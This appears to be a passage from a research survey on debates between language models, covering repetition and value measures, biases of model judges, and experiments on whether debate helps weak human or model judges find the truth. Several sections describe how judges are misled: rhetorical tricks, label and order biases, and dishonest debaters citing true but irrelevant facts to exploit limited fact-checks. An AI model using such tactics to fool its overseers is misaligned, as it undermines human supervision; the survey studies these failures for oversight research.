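Verdicts and confidence scores don't record what the debaters argued. If later speeches mostly repeat earlier ones, extra rounds give the judge more to read but little new to consider. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measured this repetition in debates between GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The models debated in six languages, with eight turns per debate, on 71 motions from the world universities championships.

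Another model divided each turn into up to four arguments. Lai's program then converted the main claim of each argument into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared it with every claim from earlier turns. A turn's score is the average similarity between its main claims and their closest earlier matches. A high score means that the speaker is repeating earlier claims, even if the wording is new.

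Scores rose as the debates went on. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because claims in the last turn can resemble any of about 27 earlier claims, while the second speaker's can resemble only about four. The rise therefore does not prove that the models ran out of things to say. But an independent judge model gave lower marks to debates with higher scores, both for how far the arguments developed and for the quality of the final arguments.

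Lai also instructed the models to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect on some group, or tradeoff in every turn. This slightly reduced similarity in all six languages. In English, similarity fell by 0.022 on the main measure, where identical claims would score 1. The marks for engagement and final quality improved significantly in English but not in Chinese, so making speeches less similar does not reliably make a debate better.

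The score is also a poor guide to whether a particular argument is repetitive. When people labelled 200 pairs of claims, their labels matched the scores only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.195). A good rebuttal often has to restate the claim it is answering, so the score can be high even when the debaters are arguing well. Chinese debates scored higher than English ones for all four models, but most of that gap disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English. The gap may therefore reflect the language or the measuring method more than the arguments.

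Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, examined which values debaters appeal to. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. For each of 60 topics, they compared a human debate from a Chinese competition with debates that five AI systems generated.

The human debates drew on 4.9 of the ten values on average, and the AI debates on 5.4 to 5.6. Only about two of the three most prominent values in a human debate were also among the top three in the matching AI debate.

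The clearest difference was that people tended to build a single speech around a few values, while the AI systems appealed to a wider range. On the motion that love is a necessity for humanity, the human speakers concentrated on benevolence and universalism, which covers equality, justice and the welfare of everyone. One of the AI systems also appealed to pleasure, conformity, achievement, security and autonomy.

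Li and colleagues then had 120 members of university debate teams judge the debates without knowing who had written them. The judges rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.01 against 5.77 out of 7). But when they compared a human debate with an AI debate, they chose the human one as more focused 74% of the time. How well GPT-5.4's style does could therefore depend on whether a judge cares more about clear appeals to values or a central case.

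The count of values is less certain than these judgements, because a model did the labelling. In a test, about a quarter of the values it assigned did not match the labels people had chosen. If the model assigns more false labels to AI-written prose than to human speech, the AI debates would seem to cover a wider range of values than they do.

Two of the systems, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2, also ended their debates with almost the same mix of values they started with. Human debaters and GPT-5.4 changed theirs more. Keeping the same values may be a sign of consistency, or it may mean that a debater was not responding to its opponent.

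### What a rating measures

A debate rating estimates how often a model would win against the same field, on similar motions, with the same rules and judges. Winning such debates is a real skill, and the stable rankings that Cao and Zhao found suggest that the ratings are not just noise. But a rating may not carry over to other word limits, and a model that persuades judge models may not persuade people.

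The rating also combines different abilities into one number. The 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues suggest that models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs. If so, averaging the results after a side swap hides the weakness. A model that argues very well for its own views and badly for others could get the same rating as one that is reasonably good at both. Separate ratings would show the difference. *The Token Games* rates each model separately for solving and setting puzzles, and a debate leaderboard could do the same for the proposition and the opposition.

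Because ratings only compare models with each other, they do not show whether the debates are good. If every model improved by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same. Keeping some old models in the tournament helps, since newer models' ratings can then rise further above theirs, but this still measures progress in winning, not in reasoning or honesty.

Moniri and colleagues acknowledge that a weak judge of open motions may also reward the debater that seems more factual instead of the one that is more factual.

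## How reliably language models judge debates

In most debates between language models, another model is the judge, so the judge's errors become errors in the results. Researchers check these judges by comparing their verdicts with people's, or by testing whether a verdict changes when they alter something that should make no difference, such as which side is labeled A.

### Ways to judge a debate

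| Method | What the judge returns | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | One side, or sometimes a tie | The judge can weigh a whole debate in one step |
| Rubric | Scores for several qualities, which a program adds up | The rubric has the right qualities and weights |
| Speech ratings | A score for each speech | A score means the same thing from one speech to the next |
| Panel | Several verdicts, which a program combines | The judges make different mistakes |

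A verdict alone is easy to produce, but when it is wrong, it doesn't show why. Scoring each side on a rubric gives more detail. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes a system where models debate whether a news item is real or fake. Judge models then divide seven points between the sides on each of five qualities: accuracy, reliability of sources, reasoning, clarity and ethics. In a debate on whether strong liquor prevents COVID-19, the side defending the claim lost 10 to 25 overall, but only 3 to 4 on clarity.

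Removing this scoring scheme made the system worse at detecting fake news. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses, fell by 3.6 points on one collection of news items and 5.1 on another. But the scheme gives clarity as much weight as accuracy. A debater defending a false claim could lose 2 to 5 on accuracy, win 4 to 3 on each of the other four qualities, and come out ahead by 18 points to 17, so the system would judge the claim real.

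The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of model for any other stage of the debate. Using the weaker GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4o lowered F1 by 6.9 points, and using GPT-4.1 raised it by 3.0.

Even people find some qualities hard to score consistently. *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* compared a panel of four models with two trained human coders on 200 contributions to House of Commons debates. The figures are Gwet's AC1, which measures agreement after correcting for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

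| Quality | Between the two human coders | Between the panel and the lead coder |
|---|---|---|
| How well speakers justify their claims | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Handling of counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The panel agreed with the lead coder almost as well as the second coder did. Agreement was lowest on counterarguments, which matter most in deciding who won a debate. A model is unlikely to match human scores closely when the human coders disagree with each other.

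### How closely models match human scores

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human judges on more than 600 annotated debate speeches. Rating a speech involves assessing how strong and relevant its arguments are, how well it is organised, and whether its style and tone are appropriate. Larger models came close to individual human judgements in some respects, but their overall judging behaviour differed substantially from that of the human judges.

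A single figure for agreement between a model and human judges can obscure the difference between scoring speeches accurately and ranking them correctly. In an invented example, people rate four speeches 2, 3, 4 and 5, and one model rates them 3, 3, 4 and 4. Its ratings are never more than a point off and their average is exactly right, but it cannot separate the two worst speeches or the two best. A second model rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. It rates every speech a point too low but ranks them all correctly, so it would be the better judge for a tournament.

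Sternlicht and colleagues also found that the strongest models may write persuasive speeches as well as people do. A model that can write a good speech therefore will not necessarily judge one as a person would. A rating of one speech is also weak evidence of how well its arguments would withstand an opponent.

Tiwari, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *DebateBench*, set a harder test using whole debates. They collected 32 British Parliamentary debates from major tournaments, including past world championships, with the official results. The models received a transcript and a long set of instructions adapted from the world championships' judging manual. They had three tasks:

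- **Rank the four teams.** The error is the number of places by which each team's predicted rank differs from its real one, added up over the four teams.
- **Score each speech from 50 to 100.** The error is the difference from the judges' score.
- **Rank the eight speeches.** The error works as it does for teams.

OpenAI's o1 did best at both kinds of ranking, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was unreliable. On the team ranking, all three models had an average error of about 1, which appears to mean one place per team. Random guessing would do nearly as well, with an average error of 1.25 places (1.5 for a team that came first or last, and 1 for a team that came second or third).

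The models were less accurate at scoring speeches than their results suggest. Their scores came within 5 points of the judges' about 70% of the time, but Tiwari and colleagues point out that this is a generous margin, because the judges' own scores had a standard deviation of only 2.69. Giving every speech the average score of 80.25 would come within 5 points at least 71% of the time, whatever the distribution of scores, and about 94% of the time if the scores followed a bell curve.

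DebateBench does not compare the models with a second panel of human judges, so it's unclear how much of the error a good human judge would also make. The human judges heard the speeches, whereas the models read automatic transcripts that another model had cleaned up and people had then checked. The benchmark shows that models were poor judges of long debates in early 2025. All three models it tested are now far behind the best ones, and no newer results seem to be available, so it's unclear how well current models judge such debates.

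### The order of the options and the names of the sides

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged written debates from the website debate.org. The researchers varied the labels of the two sides and the order in which the prompt's final question listed them. Both models favoured the side listed second. They also favoured the label B over A, and −1 over 1.

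The most striking results come from a small test on 52 Intelligence Squared debates, from the archive that Zhang and colleagues used. The opposition had won 26 of them. The table shows how many GPT-4 awarded to the opposition.

| | Question lists the opposition second | Question lists the opposition first |
|---|---|---|
| **Opposition is B** | 49 of 52 (94%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |
| **Opposition is A** | 18 of 52 (35%) | 2 of 52 (4%) |

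The speeches were the same in all four cases. Changing both the label and the order reversed at least 47 of the 52 verdicts.

The effect was much weaker on debate.org, where swapping A and B changed GPT-4's verdict in only 40 of about 1,300 debates. Those debates average about 1,600 words, while the Intelligence Squared transcripts average more than 17,000, including what the host and audience say. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge relies more on superficial cues when it loses track of a long argument. Another is that a swing in the audience vote is hard to predict from a transcript, which would leave GPT-4 with little besides those cues to base its verdict on.

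Researchers usually correct for order effects by asking for a verdict in every arrangement and combining the answers. Averaged over the four cells of the table, GPT-4 named the opposition the winner in 42% of the debates, which is much closer to the true 50%. Averaging makes the totals fairer, but it doesn't show who won a debate if the verdict depends on the arrangement, so researchers should treat such a debate as undecided.

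A fixed correction would be risky because the direction of the bias can vary between experiments. Liu, Liu and He note that *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 had the opposite preference, for the option listed first.

GPT-3.5 showed hardly any preference between the labels M and N, which are next to each other in the alphabet like A and B but do not usually stand for first and second. Researchers still have to test labels on the judge they plan to use. When Liu, Liu and He swapped the labels P and C, GPT-4 changed its verdict in 140 debates, and 134 of those changes favoured the side labelled C. Swapping the words "Pro" and "Con" caused a different problem, because the swapped labels contradict the speeches and may make it unclear which side each label refers to.

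In a pilot test, asking GPT-3.5 for an explanation before its verdict moved it towards the proposition by more than removing the order effect did. The instruction therefore seems to have added a second bias in the opposite direction instead of correcting the order effect.

*Debate-to-Detect* reports more encouraging results for its rubric and panel. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 of 200 verdicts, and renaming the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed nine. But these debates were about whether news items were real, which often leaves less room for doubt than a debate between two good cases. Both counts also include any verdicts that would have changed if the same debate had been run again. The new names were not entirely neutral, since "Skeptic" still identifies the side that doubts the story.

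### The last speaker

Judges can also favour the side that speaks last. To test for this, Liu, Liu and He assembled a set of debates in which the website's voters had chosen the last speaker as the winner exactly half the time. When the sides were labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 gave 64% of its verdicts to the last speaker and GPT-4 gave 55%.

GPT-4's bias was smaller, but the problem persisted in a later model. In 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the second speaker when judging sequential debates. Those results are harder to interpret because the second speaker's extra reply may have strengthened its case. The debate.org test largely avoids this difficulty, since any real advantage of speaking last should already have influenced the voters.

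Researchers cannot correct a judge's bias from speaking order by rearranging the transcript of a sequential debate, because replies would then come before the speeches they answer. They have to run the debate again with the other side starting, or use simultaneous turns and swap the order of the speeches within each round.

### Judging questions that have no agreed answer

On an open motion, a judge's own opinion can influence the verdict. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether it is better to have many friends or a few close ones. They tested five models in three roles:

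1. **Answering.** The model chose a side or said the question was debatable.
2. **Judging.** The model compared a short answer for each side, or scored each answer separately from 0 to 10. A tie counted as neutral.
3. **Debating.** Two copies of the model debated for three rounds, and a third copy named a winner or a tie after reading the debate in both orders.

Models were usually most neutral when they answered questions themselves. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when they compared two answers, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged a debate. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model that gives balanced answers will also judge debates in a balanced way.

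The researchers then tried every combination of judge and debaters. The number of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, whichever model was debating, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 62% to 65%.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their original stance whatever the debaters say. The tie rates alone do not establish this, because they measure how often a judge picked a winner, not whether it kept picking the same side. A judge can also rate one side's arguments higher without agreeing with that side, as human debate judges often do.

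Several changes to the procedure can make a judge more neutral:

- **Offering a tie.** Early tests with GPT-4o suggested that models seldom take a neutral position unless the prompt lists it as an option.
- **Scoring the sides separately.** This produced more ties than a direct comparison on many kinds of question. Some of them may simply be due to the scale, since two answers of slightly different quality can both get 8 out of 10.
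- **Using a judge from another model family.** This prevents a model from judging its own copies. But the tie rates show that replacing the judge can greatly change the results without indicating which judge is right.

A panel of judges from several model families helps only if the judges' biases differ. If they share a bias, their agreement makes the mistake look more certain. A ranking can stay much the same when the judge changes, as it mostly did in Cao and Zhao's tournament, but individual verdicts are less stable, as the 58% agreement in the LLM Debate Benchmark shows.

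### Agreeing with people and being right

Nearly all these tests score models against human verdicts. On 75 of the debate.org debates, GPT-4 matched the website's voters 84% of the time, while two of the researchers did so 77% and 79% of the time, a difference of only four or five debates. Even if the difference is real, it shows that GPT-4 was better at predicting the vote, which doesn't require knowing which side was right.

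The voters may also have been biased. The side that spoke last won about two-thirds of the debates on the site, and Liu, Liu and He suspect that speaking last helped. If so, a model that learned to imitate these voters would score well partly by copying their mistakes.

When the answer is known, researchers can measure agreement and accuracy separately. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people and models judged debates about factual COVID-19 claims. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, but model and human judges agreed on only 67.9% of verdicts.

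If each claim is either true or false, these figures imply that the model and the people were both right about 54% of the time, both wrong 14% of the time, and split the remaining 32%. The model was therefore also wrong on nearly half of the claims that the people got wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, it would have been wrong on about 30% of them. A human checking a model judge would catch some errors, but fewer than if their errors were unrelated.

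People are also swayed by how a debate is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two models. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the debates covered only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed for each story. The 63% comes from two stories and the 41% from the other two, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the stories were.

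The same experiment gives better evidence about rhetorical tricks, because the researchers applied them to both sides of every story. One side might use needless jargon, fallacies or extra length, or return to an early point to anchor the reader's judgement. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

The researchers had first tested the debates on six model judges and kept only those in which the trick persuaded at least one model and turned none against the side using it. Any trick that worked on people had therefore already worked on at least one model, so a human judge and a model judge could agree on a verdict because the same trick had misled them both.

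## Whether debate brings a judge closer to the truth

When a question has a known answer, the result of a debate is the judge's accuracy (how often the judge picks that answer) rather than which side won. Debate has usually raised accuracy when the debaters could read something the judge could not. Without that advantage, results range from clear gains to clear losses.

### The design and its comparisons

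Researchers take a question with one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, and assign each debater one of the two. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the speeches and chooses an answer. A judge who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

The judge can know less than the debaters in two ways. In experiments with an information gap, the debaters can read a text, such as a short story, that the judge cannot. In the other experiments, everyone sees the same question, but the judge is a weaker model or a person without expertise.

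Accuracy after a debate means little until researchers compare it with something:

| Comparison | What the judge gets | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | The question and both answers | Whether debate adds to what the judge already knew |
| Judging with the source | The text the debaters can read | How much the judge loses by relying on debaters |
| Consultancy | One adviser, who argues for an assigned answer and usually takes questions | Whether having an opponent helps |
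| Open consultancy | One adviser, who argues for the answer it believes | Whether an opponent still helps when the adviser is sincere |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced consultancy as a worst case of a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to get higher ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. To imitate this, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. If *p* is the share of questions on which the consultant is right, the judge's accuracy is:

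**accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the consultant is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when it is wrong)**

Setting *p* at 0.5 makes the comparison with debate fair in one sense, because the judge starts with even odds in both setups. It also makes consultancy easy to beat, since real advisers are usually right more than half the time.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, these short debates did not make human judges significantly more accurate.

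*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a better result in 2023 from longer debates, most of them between members of a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. They could end a session at any time but lost points for each extra round, and a third of their mistakes came when they stopped too early. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

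Stronger models changed that. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question and let debaters show the judge verified quotations from the story.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive by generating several versions of each speech and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate when both debaters improved, but less accurate when a consultant did. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern. But the developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have put whichever one had to defend the false answer at a disadvantage.

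Kenton and colleagues then tested whether the gains depended on hiding the text. They ran nine tasks, six of which, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no information gap. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But on text questions without a gap, it hardly beat judging alone: GPT-3.5 improved significantly, Gemini Pro 1.0 did not, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse with debate when it judged copies of itself. On the reading tasks, every judge did best by reading the article, so debate is an imperfect substitute for a source the judge can't use.

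The study also tested open consultancy, in which a single adviser chooses which answer to argue for. The judge believed the adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Because the advisers chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, the small loss on right answers partly offset the large gain on wrong ones. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with debate.

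### Votes before and after, with a known answer

More recent experiments with people borrow the before-and-after vote from Oxford-style debate. On an open motion, a swing shows only which way the audience moved. When one side is known to be true, every change of mind is either a correction (from wrong to right) or a reversal (from right to wrong), so:

**accuracy after = accuracy before + corrections − reversals**

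All three terms are shares of the whole group. A 10-point swing towards the true side is now an improvement in judgement, whichever side argued better.

The audience vote is still a flawed measure because its result depends on the starting position. If the judges learned nothing and tossed a coin for their second answer, a group that started at 40% accuracy would gain 10 points on average, and a group that started at 85% would lose 35. The final accuracy therefore matters as much as the gain.

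### COVID-19 claims and divided judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used this measure with 68 human judges and 121 claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources in both roles.

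| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The figures of 15.2 and 4.7 points are debate's leads over consultancy, not improvements in the judges' accuracy, and the second could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to a single adviser, who made mainstream judges less accurate.

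The opponent in a debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning a correct answer. Mainstream judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15.5% of sessions under both methods, but they switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

Consultants were more persuasive when they told the truth. When a consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Judges' accuracy still fell slightly because more of them had started out right than wrong, so consultants had more chances to mislead judges than to correct them. Truth may not always have this advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence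 in their first answer.

Debate's lead over consultancy depends on how often the consultant is right. The published figures imply that judges ended up right in 84% of sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% with a false one. By the formula above, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy if the consultant were right on 70% of claims. With a more reliable consultant, debate would be less accurate on average, provided that judges trusted the consultant no more or less than before. Anyone mainly worried about a confident consultant with a false answer would still choose debate.

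The researchers also gave GPT-4o judges human-like profiles, with matching beliefs about the pandemic. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a profile. So the framing of a model judge matters, though GPT-4o may have known some of the answers.

### Unfamiliar science and 507 people

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues used ten little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each topic had ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with no hidden text to quote from. About half of the judges began with a correct belief about the general topic and half with a false one.

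| What people did | Right before | Right after | p, adjusted for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

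The large gain in the first row started from an unusually low score. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 people were right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had answered by coin toss after the debate, their score would have risen by almost 9 points on average, compared with the actual 16, and they would have had 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. The final score is also not clearly better than consultancy's, because chance could easily produce a 9-point difference between groups this small.

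The fourth row strengthens the case because those people read the same kind of debate and voted again before they talked to anybody. Across the two groups, about 61% of 219 people were correct. Random guessing would produce that result about once in a thousand tries. Debate therefore probably does help people on these questions, by closer to 10 points than 16.

Carro and colleagues infer from the second row that the benefit carries over to related questions. It may, but the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with no benefit.

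People's confidence was also informative. Among those at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest elsewhere, although a threshold of 85% would leave only about a quarter of them.

#### Juries

Carro and colleagues regrouped the same people's answers to see how small juries would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3% (p = .028 for both gains).

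Most of this follows from arithmetic. If three people vote independently and each is right with probability *q*, then:

**chance that the majority is right = *q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)**

This gives 66% for *q* = 0.61, roughly where individuals stood after the debate, and 46% for *q* = 0.475, roughly where they started. Voting amplifies the voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong, so it helps only once the debate has moved them above 50%. If a debate misled most of its judges, a jury would be wrong more often than a single person.

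Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A vote takes less effort and was at least as accurate.

#### Models as judges

The same debates gave mixed results with language models as judges. These figures are for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before | After | p |
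|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

GPT-5.2's gain amounts to 11 verdicts out of 198, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell from 84.4% to 76.6% under consultancy. The collapse of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, is the clearest result in the table.

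Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their answers and might make them worse. To avoid this problem, the researchers instructed the judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed judges further towards whatever belief they had been given. But the instructions told judges both to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it for a sufficiently strong reason, so a judge that kept its assigned belief may only have been following the first instruction.

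Juries of models did not help much either. Voting brought no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. In panels made up of copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong one.

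Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic profiles, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

In the experiments described so far, exactly one debater was right. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako studied what happens when every debater may be wrong, as can occur in practice. Models wrote and defended their own solutions to programming and logic problems, so they could all be right or all be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one.

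Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when both debaters were wrong. On programming problems with models from the GPT-5 family, the judge recognised that both were wrong 62% of the time after separate consultancies and 11% of the time after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

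Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal then changed the format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). One model, the proposer, gives a solution, and a critic chooses whether to agree with it. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this format with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that approved everything would have 61% accuracy if 61% of the solutions were correct, but a macro-F1 of only 0.38. An update to the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics:

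| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
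| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count debate as a gain over consultancy in five of the eight pairings. The gain for gpt-oss in mathematics disappears under a tougher comparison, with a judge who sees only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there because hearing a one-sided defence had made the judge worse than seeing the solution alone.

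The update describes the condition for success as a threshold of ability in the judge. That is a fair summary of the programming results, where only the strongest judge benefited. But solving ability alone does not predict the outcome across tasks: Gemini 3 Flash could solve just 12.5% of the logic problems by itself and gained a lot, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues give a more exact condition in the original paper, which has two parts:

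- The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

Neither part held where debate failed. For instance, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 16% to 31% when a critic was present. Because the experiment had five pairings and both parts failed together, it cannot show whether either part alone would be enough.

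It is also unclear how much checking the successful judges did. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. When the critic was wrong, the recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge, meaning the share of cases it labelled correctly, fell from 0.88 to 0.47. Some of that fall must come from harder questions, but the researchers suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's answers without checking them. If so, the judge gains accuracy by trusting a better model, which works only while that model is honest.

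A commenter on the update made the related objection that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, but debate improved plain accuracy too, by about 11 points on both logic pairings and 8 on the successful programming pairing.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the successful programming and logic pairings, where one critique did as well as a full exchange. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that three rounds were no better than one. Extra rounds may matter more for weaker judges, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found during training.

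### A few facts can mislead

An obvious way to help a judge who knows too little is to let it check some of the claims. A small experiment in 2026 tried this with 106 questions about invented worlds. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated with access to a description of the world. The judge could not read the description but could have another model check particular statements against it.

| Checks allowed | False side's wins, 70B judge | False side's wins, 8B judge |
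|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes on a smaller sample of 39 debates. A few checks were worse than none for two reasons. Sometimes the answer to a check was misleading. For example, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute" and was told no, because the text confirmed the payment but did not mention disputes. At other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. The smaller judge mostly made this second mistake.

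The larger judge's 98% score without any checks is suspicious, since it knew nothing about these worlds. The true answers may have been recognisable from their detail, and checking may have distracted the judge from this clue, which would be missing from real questions. The second mistake is still realistic, because a debater who knows that the judge can verify only two claims has good reason to include some true ones that prove nothing.

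### Why the results conflict

The table puts the main accuracy results side by side. Where judges voted twice, the second column gives their first vote.

| Experiment and judge | Alone or before | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people | 63% | 70% | 60% |
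| Carro and colleagues, people | 41% | 58% | 49% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

The information gap is the best-supported explanation for the differences. Gains were largest when debaters could quote from a story the judge had never seen, and smallest or negative when the judge already knew most of the answers. Part of the judges' apparent good judgement in the reading experiments therefore comes from being shown evidence they lacked. This is useful in practice, because a supervisor often cannot read everything a model has read. But the experiments are weaker evidence about whether debate helps with questions where the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

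Whether debate helps also depends on the judge's ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge's success rose with its general ability, while the debaters' success stayed flat. Very weak judges often gained nothing from a debate or got worse, as Gemma 7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B did.

A judge can also be too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap is intermediate, which is consistent with its failures when the gap was small or large. It is less consistent with the results for human judges, who improved even though they were presumably the furthest from Claude Opus 4.5. People may differ from small models in some other way, such as being better at following an argument they could not have produced.

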